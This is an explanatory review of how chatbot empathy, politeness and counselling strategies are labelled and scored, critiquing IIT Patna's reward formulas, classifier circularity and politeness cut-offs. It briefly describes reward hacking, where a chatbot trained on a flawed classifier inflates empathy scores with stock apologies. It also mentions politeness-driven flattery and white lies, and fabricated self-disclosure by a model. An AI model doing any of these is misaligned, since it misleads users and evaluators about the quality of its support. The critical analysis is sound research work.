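# Empathy and Politeness in Language Model Responses: How They Are Counted and What the Counts Show

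## What empathy, politeness and counselling strategies mean in a chatbot's reply

Researchers who study how chatbots treat people often label each utterance in the replies and count the labels. An utterance is a whole turn in some studies and a single sentence in others. Typical labels are "empathetic", "polite" and "reassurance". A label's prevalence is the share of utterances that carry it, and headline figures for how empathetic a model is are usually prevalences.

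Suppose a user types, "I failed my driving test again this morning, and my dad had taken the day off to come with me." A generic reply might be, "I'm so sorry to hear that. That sounds really hard, and your feelings are completely valid. I'm here if you'd like to talk." A specific reply might be, "I'm sorry, what a rotten morning. It sounds as if having your dad there made it worse, as though you'd wasted his day too. Did he say anything on the way home?"

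Most labelling schemes would mark both replies as empathetic and polite. But the generic reply would suit someone whose cat had died just as well, while the specific reply would confuse that person. Scripted empathy is empathetic wording that stays much the same whoever receives it. Attunement means that the reply fits what a particular person feels and changes when those feelings change.

### Empathy

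Empathy can mean several things. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person feels and why. Here, that means recognising that the user is probably less upset about the licence than embarrassed in front of a parent. Affective empathy means sharing the feeling or being moved by it, as when a friend winces at the news, though a few AI papers use the term for producing a fitting response. Concern means caring how the person fares, which is possible without knowing what is wrong. Psychologists have never agreed on which of these count as empathy. Some definitions mostly list tender feelings, while one that is influential in medicine puts understanding first.

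*The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides empathy into three phases: a listener resonates inwardly with what someone expresses, the listener tries to convey that understanding, and the other person takes it in or doesn't. Barrett-Lennard saw room for "considerable slippage" between the phases and expected measures from different phases to agree only moderately at best. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) thought this was perhaps the most practical conception of empathy for their meta-analysis of therapy research. The phases correspond to felt empathy, expressed empathy (wording that conveys concern or understanding, whether or not it is felt) and perceived empathy (how empathetic a reader or recipient judges the reply to be). A label on a chatbot's text concerns expressed empathy and doesn't settle the dispute over whether a machine can empathise.

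Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, had raters judge what one utterance from each of about 1,800 customer-support conversations expressed, and rate on a five-point scale how it would come across. Utterances that expressed sympathy scored 3.48 for perceived sympathy, against 3.04 for the rest. For perceived understanding, the scores were closer, at 4.01 and 3.94. Utterances that clarified something scored 4.11 for perceived understanding, against 3.95 for the rest, and apologies made practically no difference. The support staff were human and the raters were not the customers, so these figures provide little direct evidence about chatbots. They do suggest that a sympathetic phrase mainly makes a speaker seem sympathetic and does less to make them seem to understand.

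Much of the later work on expressed empathy uses the EPITOME scheme. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) built it for online forums where untrained people support one another, and describe it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Each response gets a score in three categories: 0 for no communication of empathy, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. Their example responses all answer someone who wrote that an anxiety attack was coming on.

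| Category | What the response does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses the supporter's warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Conveys an understanding of feelings or experiences inferred from the post | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences that the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

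Under these rules, the generic reply to the driving-test message should score about four points out of six. "I'm so sorry" names an emotion, so it should earn a 2 for emotional reactions. "That sounds really hard" should earn a 2 for interpretations because it closely resembles "That must be terrible", which Sharma and colleagues give as a strong interpretation. An offer to talk does not count as an exploration. Human supporters on the forum TalkLife averaged 1.09. The specific reply scores higher than the generic one only because it asks about the drive home, and the two would tie without that question.

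So "strong" in EPITOME means explicit, and an explicit phrase can still be a stock one. Most of the labels can also be predicted without seeing what the person in distress wrote. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier (a model that assigns labels to text) on about 10,000 pairs of posts and responses, which crowdworkers had labelled with good agreement by the standards of the field. When they trained a version without the original posts, accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the category and the forum. The loss was larger, up to eight points, on a score that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, so the post did matter for some cases. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), which reuses the EPITOME data, cites a 2023 finding by Lee and colleagues that models doing this sort of task tend to ignore the speaker's context.

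### Politeness

Much of the research on politeness starts from *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987), which studied Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and proposed one model for all three. Its central idea is "face", the public self-image that each person wants others to respect. Positive face is the wish for others to appreciate and approve of that self-image. Negative face is the wish to act freely, without imposition. Ordinary talk constantly threatens both. Criticism threatens positive face, and requests and advice threaten negative face because they press the hearer to do something.

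Imagine that the chatbot is to advise more lessons before the next test. Brown and Levinson distinguish four ways of going about it:

- Bald on record, with no softening: "Take five more lessons before you rebook."
- Positive politeness, which attends to the wish for approval: "It took guts to go back. Let's get you a few more lessons and you'll have it."
- Negative politeness, which attends to the wish for freedom: "It might be worth taking a few more lessons, if you have the time."
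- Off record, which only hints: "Some people find that a bit more practice settles the nerves."

The choice of strategy depends on the weight of the threat, which the model defines as W = D + P + R, where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker and R is the size of the imposition. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) draws on the same four strategies in experiments with language-model agents that play social-deduction games.

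Both driving-test replies are polite by this account. In the generic one, "your feelings are completely valid" offers approval and "if you'd like to talk" leaves the user free to decline. Politeness and empathy overlap, since Brown and Levinson count giving sympathy and understanding among the techniques of positive politeness. They also include avoiding disagreement, even by telling white lies, so a system that maximises politeness in this sense may tell people what they want to hear.

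Researchers usually measure politeness by counting features of wording. *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil et al., 2013) treats greetings and positive words as signs of positive politeness, and other cues as attempts to reduce an imposition, "at least in appearance". That qualification matters because an utterance's effect on someone's face does not determine how polite it sounds. *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (2024) stresses that knowing two messages impose the same duty to respond does not tell us how polite a reader will find them.

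Some researchers doubt that face belongs in this field. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) argues that the concept may be too strong for dealings with a computer, that it may vary between cultures, and that its rules are hard to turn into design. The first objection seems fair for the chatbot, which arguably has no face to lose, but the user can still lose face.

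### Counselling strategies

A counselling strategy is the purpose an utterance serves in a helping conversation. Many chatbot studies use the list from ESConv, a set of conversations between crowdworkers who played a person seeking help and a supporter. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) adapted the list's seven strategies, plus a leftover category, from Clara Hill's textbook model of helping skills. The purposes below follow the definitions in *EmoDynamiX* (2024), a system for predicting which strategy should come next, and the examples apply them to the driving test.

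| Strategy | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Help the person set out the problem | "Which part went wrong this time?" |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Put the person's words more simply | "So you failed, and your dad was there for it." |
| Reflection of feelings | Describe what the person feels | "You sound embarrassed that he came." |
| Self-disclosure | Share a similar experience | "I failed mine three times." |
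| Affirmation and reassurance | Affirm strengths and encourage | "Going back for another try took nerve." |
| Providing suggestions | Propose a way forward | "You could book a lesson on roundabouts." |
| Information | Offer facts or resources | "Many people need more than one attempt." |
| Others | Anything else | "You're welcome." |

A response can use a counselling strategy without being empathetic. One that only gives advice or only states facts scores zero in EPITOME, but ESConv counts it as a valid strategy. The response doesn't have to be honest either. If a language model writes "I failed mine three times" about driving tests, the sentence counts as self-disclosure even though the model has never taken one.

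The ESConv labels also reflect what each supporter meant to do, because supporters had to choose a strategy before writing a message to carry it out. A chatbot's reply comes with no such record, so when researchers label it afterwards, they or their classifier have to infer its purpose from the words.

### ELIZA and the scripted reply

Programs produced replies that seemed understanding long before language models existed. In January 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* described a program that held typed conversations roughly in the manner of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the client's own statements back. ELIZA scanned each message for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried its templates in turn until one matched. It then put the leftover words into a stock phrase. In Weizenbaum's illustration, "I am" followed by any words becomes "How long have you been" followed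 by the same words, whatever they mean. If a message had no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

In the sample conversation, the user writes that a boyfriend says the user is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it. Under EPITOME, that reply would presumably count as an emotional reaction. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that the program was not human. He attributed much of this effect to the users, who assumed the program had background knowledge and insight that it lacked. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the depth of these conversations surprised Weizenbaum.

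ELIZA shows that a procedure with no understanding can produce sympathetic wording. Current models work nothing like ELIZA, and it is not evidence that they lack understanding. Weizenbaum's test for understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and he thought that keeping a conversation going proved little.

### Four signs of attunement

In psychotherapy research, empathy involves more than warm wording. *Empathy*, a text on how therapists empathise, describes "communicative attunement" as a continuing effort to stay with the client's experience from moment to moment. *Attunement as the Core of Therapist-Expressed Empathy* (Macaulay, Toukmanian and Gordon, 2007) tried to measure it in 40 segments of therapy with 20 mildly to moderately depressed clients. Trained judges rated how far each thing the therapist said touched on what seemed to matter to the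 client just then (attunement), how tentative it was, and how far it led the client to explore personal meanings. Other judges rated the therapist's empathy. Attunement correlated with empathy at 0.69, while tentativeness, which is close to what Brown and Levinson call hedging, correlated at only 0.14. When all three qualities went into one statistical model, only attunement significantly predicted empathy. The sample was small, and the therapists were human.

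A chatbot's attunement should be observable in four ways. These are this reference's working criteria, not a published scale, and none of them requires the model to feel anything.

1. The reply gets the feeling right. The user with the failed test is probably embarrassed, so a warm reply about fear of traffic would be a misreading. The best authority is the user, and where researchers cannot ask, they have to make do with outside judges.

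2. The reply is specific to this person. A simple check is to paste it under a stranger's message and see whether it still works. Repeating the user's own words is weak evidence, since ELIZA managed that with a template.

3. The reply changes when the situation changes. Suppose the user adds, "Honestly, I'm relieved, I never wanted to drive." The condolences should go. If the user adds only that it was raining, the reply should stay much as it was. An experimenter can alter one fact at a time and compare the results.

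4. The reply withholds comfort or agreement where these would be wrong. Suppose the user writes, "I'm sick of tests, so I'm driving to work on my own tomorrow anyway." Telling this person that the feelings are valid, and stopping there, would be a bad answer.

The usual label sets don't capture the fourth sign well. Hill's model has a middle stage, insight, in which the helper leads people to a deeper understanding of themselves. Liu and colleagues replaced it with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's behaviour is difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters. They also left out challenging, which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs. That was sensible for crowdworkers, but it leaves no label for a reply that mainly disagrees. On EPITOME, "Please don't drive alone until you've passed" would score zero because it is only advice, while "I'm so sorry, that sounds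 really hard" would keep its four points.

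## Counts made by trained classifiers in counselling systems

People can label a few thousand replies by hand, but a chatbot under development produces far more. So researchers usually train a classifier on human labels and use it to label the rest. The percentage they report depends on the classifier as well as the chatbot.

A research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Patna has built a series of counselling chatbots this way. *Help Me Heal*, which Mishra, Priya and Ekbal presented in 2023 at AAAI, a large AI conference, describes one that offers mental health and legal counselling to crime victims. They built it on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, so its scores don't show how chatbots behave in 2026. The scoring method is still in use.

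### From role-play to labels

No suitable counselling dialogues existed, so Mishra and colleagues recruited six employees to create them. The employees talked in pairs, one as the counsellor and the other as a victim, with roles assigned at random. Their stories came from news items and case studies about crimes against women and children, and ranged from domestic violence and stalking to financial fraud. The legal information came from government websites and Indian statutes. The employees produced 1,006 dialogues with nearly 28,000 utterances.

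Under the guidelines, whoever played the counsellor was to be patient, empathetic and respectful. The role-players' counsellor lines later serve as the standard for the chatbot, so the standard comes from conversations with a colleague who was pretending to be in distress.

Each counsellor utterance received three labels. The first was one of eleven counselling strategies:

| Strategy | What the counsellor does |
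|---|---|
| Problem assessment | Asks what happened, to whom, when, where, why and how |
| Confidentiality assurance | Promises privacy |
| Motivational directive | Encourages patience, optimism and activities that bring relief |
| Emotional support | Offers comfort and a safe place to talk |
| Counselling support | Gives the details of a professional counsellor |
| Reassurance | Makes clear that the victim is not at fault and not alone |
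| Legal awareness | Explains rights and laws |
| Reporting assistance | Explains step by step how to report the crime |
| Safety guidance | Gives safety tips |
| Credibility assurance | Cites credentials or organisations to earn trust |
| No strategy | Does none of these |

The second label was for politeness (impolite, neutral or polite) and the third for empathy (empathetic or not). Because the empathy label has only two values, "I'm so sorry" counts as much as a remark that names exactly what a person is afraid of.

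Three annotators labelled 210 of the dialogues by hand. Mishra and colleagues then ran classifiers over the other 796 and had the same annotators check the output. This saves a lot of work, but an annotator who sees a plausible label may let it stand, and the classifier's guess then becomes part of the standard. The final classifiers, made by further training a model called RoBERTa-large, reached accuracies of 92.3% for strategy, 99.0% for politeness and 97.7% for empathy. These figures are very high for concepts that are hard to define, which may be partly because classifiers had proposed most of the labels.

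### Training the chatbot, and a puzzling formula

The chatbot first learned by imitation. One copy of GPT-2 learned to predict the counsellor's next line and another learned to predict the victim's. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes whatever earns a high reward more likely. At each point in a dialogue the model wrote three candidate replies, and each received a reward made of five parts:

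R = 0.3R₁ + 0.2R₂ + 0.2R₃ + 0.2R₄ + 0.1R₅

R₁, R₂ and R₃ compare the candidate's strategy, politeness and empathy with those of the reference reply, which is the line the human counsellor wrote at that point. R₄ rewards coherence, measured by the candidate's similarity to the reference reply, the user's last message and the counsellor's previous line. R₅ rewards a candidate for sharing few words with the chatbot's previous reply.

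The stated aim was for the chatbot to be empathetic where the human counsellor was and matter-of-fact elsewhere, rather than as empathetic as possible throughout. This seems sensible, since someone asking for a helpline number mostly needs the number.

The printed formula doesn't achieve this, however. For empathy it amounts to:

R₃ = P(c) − β Σᵢ Pᵢ(r)

Here P(c) is the classifier's probability for the reference reply, Pᵢ(r) is its probability that the candidate reply r has label i, and β is a penalty factor, which Mishra and colleagues set to 2. The sum runs over all the labels. But a standard classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its labels, so the sum is 1 for every reply.

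If a reference reply has a P(c) of 0.95, two very different candidates can receive the same empathy reward. The classifier might give "You must have been terrified when he followed you home" 0.9 for empathetic and 0.1 for not empathetic, and give "What is your age?" 0.1 and 0.9. Each pair sums to 1, so both candidates receive a reward of 0.95 − 2 × 1 = −1.05, and training would not favour either one. The strategy and politeness rewards have the same form. Together the three carry 70% of the weight, and only coherence and non-repetition would distinguish the candidates.

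The formula would work if the sum covered only the wrong labels. The first candidate would then get 0.95 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.75, and the second 0.95 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.85. Perhaps the researchers meant this and wrote the formula incorrectly, but we would need the training code to see what they calculated.

### What CoStr, Pol and Emp measure

Mishra and colleagues report three main scores, for counselling strategy (CoStr), politeness (Pol) and empathy (Emp). They compare their system with its starting point, ARDM, an earlier design that learns only by imitation. They also test a version of their system with the reward set to zero. Human evaluators rated the same qualities from 1 to 5.

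| System | CoStr | Pol | Emp | Strategy rating | Politeness rating | Empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARDM | 75.24% | 89.1% | 41.3% | 3.04 | 3.83 | 2.13 |
| Zero reward | 77.13% | 90.1% | 42.6% | 3.39 | 3.96 | 2.28 |
| Full system | 80.30% | 92.54% | 46.4% | 3.94 | 4.41 | 2.85 |

A reward of zero provides nothing to learn from, so the first two rows should be about equal. Their percentages differ by one to two points, which is a rough estimate of how much these scores vary for reasons unrelated to the reward. The full system beats the zero-reward version by 3.17, 2.44 and 3.8 points, which is more than that variation, but not by much.

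The percentages are harder to interpret because the paper describes them in two ways. Mishra and colleagues first define Pol and Emp as the number of polite and empathetic utterances that the system generates, and CoStr as the number that contain a counselling strategy. By that definition, the percentages would show how often each feature appears. A few lines later, they write that the classifiers' accuracy on the test set provides the scores. Accuracy normally means agreement with a correct answer, so the percentages would instead show the share of utterances whose label matches that of the reference reply.

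The two can differ a great deal. Suppose that a chatbot writes 100 utterances. In 50 places the reference reply is empathetic, and the chatbot also produces 50 empathetic utterances, but only 30 of them fall in the right places:

| | Reference is empathetic | Reference is not |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is empathetic | 30 | 20 |
| Chatbot is not | 20 | 30 |

Prevalence is 50%, as it should be. Correctness is 60%, because the 30 matching empathetic utterances and the 30 matching plain ones both count. If the chatbot had placed its 50 empathetic utterances at random, correctness would have been about 50%, so 60% is not much better than chance. With a prevalence of 50%, correctness could be anywhere from 0%, if every empathetic utterance were in the wrong place, to 100%.

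The 46.4% for Emp is almost certainly a prevalence, meaning that the system was empathetic in a little under half of its utterances. There are only two empathy labels, so a correctness of 46.4% would be worse than tossing a coin. Either always being empathetic or never being empathetic would match the reference replies at least half the time, and a model trained to imitate those replies is unlikely to do worse than that.

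If so, the rise from 41.3% to 46.4% is not obviously an improvement, because the results cover only the three systems and give no figure for the human counsellors. The reward moved the chatbot closer to the counsellors if they were empathetic in, say, half of their lines, but further from them if they were empathetic in only a third.

The classifier behind CoStr only detects whether a reply contains any counselling strategy, so a chatbot that answered every message with "It isn't your fault" could score 100%. The 80.30% therefore doesn't show that the system uses the correct strategy, although Mishra and colleagues describe it as evidence of this.

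The human ratings are arguably the more informative half of the table. The evaluators found the system quite polite (4.41) but not very empathetic (2.85, below the middle of the scale).

### PAL and the client's emotion

Later in 2023, in *PAL to Lend a Helping Hand*, the same researchers (Mishra, Priya and Ekbal, 2023) tried to adjust politeness and empathy to how the client feels. They used 1,814 conversations with crime victims, translated from Hindi, and 258 transcripts of YouTube counselling conversations about matters such as smoking, drinking and weight, in a style called motivational interviewing. They labelled each client utterance with one of eleven emotions, and each counsellor utterance with one of three levels of politeness and one of three levels of empathy. For the politeness labels, they started from an existing classifier's scores.

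PAL's four percentages are correctness scores. Emotion-politeness and emotion-empathy consistency use classifiers that take the client's message and emotion and predict how polite or empathetic the counsellor should be. Politeness and empathy correctness use classifiers that take only the counsellor's reply. The table lists PAL's scores alongside those of GPT-2, its underlying model, and each classifier's accuracy on human dialogues.

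| Score | Crime victims: GPT-2 | Crime victims: PAL | Crime victims: classifier | YouTube: GPT-2 | YouTube: PAL | YouTube: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-politeness consistency | 62.3% | 73.7% | 81.1% | 54.1% | 61.4% | 66.4% |
| Emotion-empathy consistency | 64.6% | 75.9% | 83.5% | 52.7% | 60.7% | 65.2% |
| Politeness correctness | 65.8% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 69.4% |
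| Empathy correctness | 66.6% | 75.2% | 87.3% | 58.6% | 63.1% | 68.6% |

PAL's empathy correctness (75.2%) and the earlier system's Emp (46.4%) measure different things, so the two scores can't be meaningfully compared.

The classifier columns matter because on the YouTube conversations the empathy classifier gets nearly a third of the human replies wrong. If the researchers scored PAL against the annotators' labels, a chatbot that copied every reference reply word for word would score only about 68.6%. PAL's 63.1% would then be close to the ceiling, and the ceiling would be low. (A statistical correction for classifier error is possible if one knows what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes.)

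The YouTube collection was designed to include both good and bad counselling, and 104 of its 258 conversations are labelled "low-quality". PAL's training, validation and test sets together include all 258. Some reference replies therefore come from poor counsellors, and in those cases a reply counts as "correct" if it is exactly as empathetic as the counsellor's.

Making empathy depend on the client's emotion comes closer to attunement than counting empathetic utterances, since the reply should change when the client's feelings do. But this approach distinguishes only three levels of empathy. If a client is sad and the target level is "high", any highly empathetic sentence will meet it, including one that misses the client's point.

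PAL's sample conversation about smoking has a similar example. The chatbot asks how ready the client is to quit on a scale from one to ten, where one means not considering it at all. The client answers that they haven't even considered it, and PAL asks for the number again. The client, who sounds a little irritated, replies that they have just said so and are at one. PAL responds, "Relax, my friend!" The person who held this conversation gave it 5 out of 5 for both politeness correctness and empathy correctness. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge the repeated question and attribute it to a lack of common-sense knowledge in the reward. They may well be right, but the conversation also suggests that a chatbot can get top marks for empathy, even from a human, while ignoring the answer to its own question.

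### Rewarding and scoring with the same classifier

Each system scores politeness and empathy with the same classifiers it uses to reward them. CoStr is a partial exception because it comes from a separate yes-or-no classifier.

An empathy classifier might label nearly any response containing the word "sorry" as empathetic. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such flaws, so a chatbot rewarded by this classifier will apologise more often. When researchers use the same classifier on the test set, the chatbot's empathy score will also rise, and they cannot detect the mistake from the score. The classifier's high accuracy on human text is only limited protection, because the human counsellors were not trained to score well on it.

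If the crime-victim system was trained with the formula as printed, the classifiers had no influence on which candidate was chosen, and the circularity disappears. But then the reward for empathy can't explain the gain in empathy.

The same group reused this design. Priya and colleagues (2023), in *PARTNER*, trained another system for crime victims, rewarding it when it used the correct counselling act, politeness strategy and empathy strategy. Mishra, Priya and colleagues (2023), in *e-THERAPIST*, built a psychotherapy chatbot, again on GPT-2. Six experts wrote opening lines, GPT-J, an older language model, continued them into 1,020 dialogues, and the experts corrected the output. The chatbot was meant to adapt its manner to the user's sentiment, gender, age group and main personality trait. It scored 92.5% for politeness correctness, against 80.2% for plain GPT-2. For interpersonal behaviour,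 a set of nine labels that includes "empathetic", it scored 83.4% against 73.6%. The classifiers that produced both scores also contributed to the reward used in training.

The reward formula printed here also has a problem, though a different one from the earlier formula's. As written, it gives the chatbot a higher reward for replies that fit the true label worse. It takes the classifier's probability of the true label for the reference reply and subtracts a multiple of the same probability for the chatbot's reply. With a multiple of 2 and a reference probability of 0.9, a reply that fits the label well (0.9) gets a reward of 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, while a reply that fits it badly (0.1) gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Since the scores went up, the code presumably differs from the printed formula.

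Human ratings also rose, which is a good answer to the charge of circularity because human raters don't share a classifier's quirks. In the crime-victim study, the average empathy rating rose from 2.13 to 2.85. If the evaluators rated 60 dialogues for each system and single ratings typically vary by about a point, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.36, so a gap of 0.72 is probably not due to chance.

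Still, these human evaluations were small. The 60 dialogues came from six evaluators with postgraduate degrees, who had to imagine being crime victims. Their ratings rose on every measure. Non-repetitiveness gained 0.85, more than empathy did, and the replies grew about a sixth longer. The evaluators may have preferred the livelier chatbot overall and rated it higher on everything. PAL's human evaluation used 51 dialogues and three evaluators. PAL scored higher for empathy correctness than a version that had learned only by imitation, with 3.98 against 3.46 on the crime-victim material and 2.81 against 2.54 on the YouTube material. e-THERAPIST's evaluation used 120 dialogues, but Mishra and colleagues gave them to the same six experts who had written and corrected the training material, so the experts were judging how well a machine had learned from their own work.

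### The same percentage from a stock sentence

Even a perfect count of empathetic lines would not measure how well they fit the person. Suppose a woman has lost her savings to a caller who pretended to be from her bank. One chatbot writes replies that fit her situation. Another keeps the same practical lines but replaces every empathetic one with "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard for you." The classifier would count the same number of empathetic lines for both.

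| What she has just told the chatbot | Fitted reply | Stock version | Label of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moved the money because the caller told her it was in danger | "I'm sorry. You were trying to protect it, which makes this feel even crueller." | "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard for you." | Empathetic |
| It happened on Tuesday | "Do you still have the number that called?" | "Do you still have the number that called?" | Not empathetic |
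| She hasn't dared to tell her husband | "It sounds as if telling him frightens you more than losing the money." | "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard for you." | Empathetic |
| She would like to report the fraud | "You can file a complaint on the national cybercrime portal." | "You can file a complaint on the national cybercrime portal." | Not empathetic |
| She has told her husband, and he was kind about it | "What a relief, after dreading it all week." | "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard for you." | Empathetic |

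Both chatbots have an empathy prevalence of 60%. If the fitted replies serve as the reference, the stock version also has a correctness of 100%, even though its last line offers condolences for good news. A classifier that takes only the reply as input cannot detect this mismatch.

A reward for variety might not help, because the one in the crime-victim system compares each reply only with the previous one, and here the stock sentence never appears in two consecutive replies. The coherence reward might penalise the last line slightly, but it does not count towards the Emp score.

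Developers can use the training reward to discourage stock sentences. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, trained a system that rewrites supporters' messages to make them more empathetic. (It shares the name PARTNER with another system.) Their reward covered empathy, fluency, diversity and specificity to the context, so a stock sentence should have earned less. To find out whether this worked, one has to measure specificity separately, because a percentage of empathetic utterances would not show it.

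### Favourite strategies

CoStr doesn't record which strategy a chatbot uses. This matters because research on ESConv, the crowdworker conversations labelled with seven support strategies and a leftover category, suggests that language models often choose poorly. Researchers use the term preference bias for a model's tendency to fall back on certain strategies whether or not they suit the moment. Suppose reassurance is the right strategy in 30 of 100 turns and a model reassures people in all 100. Every turn contains a strategy, so the prevalence of strategies is 100%, but only 30% of the choices are correct.

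Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, report that language models choose support strategies with low accuracy and are considerably biased towards particular ones. They trace the bias to the limits of a model's knowledge about planning a supportive conversation. To reduce it, they use reinforcement learning with one reward for accuracy and another for confidence, meaning how far the model concentrates its probability on one strategy. The balance between the two rewards depends on whether a case falls within the model's knowledge.

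The strength of the bias seems to depend on the set-up. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) examined language models that could combine several strategies in one reply. The models still used some strategies more than others, but no single strategy dominated, contrary to what Kang and colleagues had reported in 2024. Most of the models often used reassurance, reflection of feelings, questions and suggestions, although earlier work had found that language models rarely make suggestions. Part of the reported bias may therefore come from restricting models to one strategy per turn, when human supporters often use several.

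Another complaint is that correctness scores rely on a single reference reply. "Which part went wrong this time?" and "You sound embarrassed that he came" are both decent replies to the user who failed a driving test with a parent waiting. If the human supporter asked the question, a correctness score marks the reflection as an error. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, similarly object that training on one gold-standard reply ignores the trade-offs between strategies. They used a search procedure to explore different strategies at each turn, built a dataset of preferences between the resulting replies, and trained three models on it. The models were more accurate and less biased than with ordinary training on single replies. All three were small models from 2024, with seven to nine billion parameters,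 so the result is weak evidence of how strongly the leading models of 2026 favour particular strategies.

### A newer model with the old scores

Researchers have continued to report percentages like PAL's for newer models. *Breaking Barriers* (Mishra, Burja and Ekbal, 2025) presents EDiSS, a support system for people with physical disabilities. It uses Phi-3-small, a far more capable model than GPT-2, and 6,796 dialogues that Meta's Llama 3 wrote from short openings and human annotators checked. EDiSS scored 81.5% for politeness strategy and 74.9% for empathy strategy, up from 79.1% and 71.5% before reinforcement learning. These gains of 2.4 and 3.4 points are similar to those reported in 2023.

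This paper defines its scores precisely, unlike the crime-victim paper. The researchers run the classifier on the chatbot's reply and the reference reply, and count how often it assigns both the same strategy. The 74.9% is therefore a correctness score, but it uses no human labels. A language model wrote most of the reference replies, and the classifier that labels both replies is right 85.4% of the time. The same classifier also supplies the reward.

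One of the three politeness strategies is Brown and Levinson's "bald on record", which means no softening at all. A blunt reply therefore counts as a success wherever the reference reply was blunt, so the 81.5% is not the share of polite replies either. Some of the empathy strategies, such as assurances of privacy and practical advice, do not involve empathy in the ordinary sense.

The human evaluation is better than its predecessors. Mishra and colleagues recruited ten evaluators who had not annotated the data, and collected ratings of 200 conversations. The average empathy rating rose from 3.18 before reinforcement learning to 3.85 after. Medical experts reviewed the first 50 conversations, and the evaluators then rated those again, taking the experts' comments into account. All ten evaluators were postgraduates in English linguistics, and the paper doesn't mention whether any of them had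 a disability.

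## How politeness is counted

PAL's politeness labels began as scores from the Stanford politeness classifier. Much of the later research on politeness also uses this classifier's training data. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues built the classifier for *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, to study how people word requests to one another online. They did not design it for counselling or chatbots.

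### The Stanford classifier

The requests came from Wikipedia, where editors ask one another about changes to articles, and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each had two sentences, and the second ended in a question mark. Five people living in the United States rated each of nearly 11,000 requests. Each rater imagined getting the request from a co-worker by email, then moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Some people use more of a slider than others, so the researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale before averaging the five scores for each request.

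All five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the least polite quarter of the Wikipedia requests and 51% of the most polite quarter. They agreed for only 8% and 3% of the requests in the two middle quarters. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on only the top and bottom quarters.

The classifier uses the individual words in a request and 20 cues from politeness theory. For some of these cues, the table gives the average human rating of Wikipedia requests that contain them. The average for all requests is 0, and a typical request is about 0.7 above or below that.

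| Cue | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I appreciate your help" | 0.87 |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please check this?" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Would you look at it?" | 0.47 |
| Apology | "Sorry to trouble you" | 0.36 |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you look at it?" | 0.09 |
| Negative words | "This is a terrible edit" | −0.13 |
| Direct question | "What is your source?" | −0.27 |
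| "Please" at the start | "Please stop doing this" | −0.30 |
| "You" at the start | "You deleted my paragraph" | −0.30 |

The classifier labeled 83.8% of Wikipedia requests correctly, close to the 86.7% that a new set of human raters got right. When the researchers trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier gives each new request a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the request belongs with the polite quarter rather than the impolite one. The score doesn't measure how polite a request is, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a request is twice as polite as one that scores 0.45.

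### Cut-offs

Reporting a percentage requires deciding which scores count as polite. For PAL, Mishra and colleagues treated scores below 0.5 as impolite, scores from 0.5 to 0.65 as low politeness, and scores above 0.65 as high politeness. They chose the boundary between low and high by inspecting a small sample.

Suppose that ten counsellor lines score 0.31, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56, 0.58, 0.62, 0.64, 0.67 and 0.81. The results depend heavily on where the boundaries lie:

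| Cut-offs | Impolite | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.65 (PAL's) | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Lowering the upper cut-off by 0.05 doubles the share of highly polite lines, although the lines themselves are the same.

These scores are invented, but real ones also fall in this region. When Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues ran the classifier on Stack Exchange, requests about the programming language Python averaged 0.47 and requests about Ruby averaged 0.59. By PAL's cut-offs, the average Python request is impolite and the average Ruby request is mildly polite. A reader of both would probably not notice such a divide. Human raters also agreed least about requests in the middle of the scale, and the classifier's training data included none of these.

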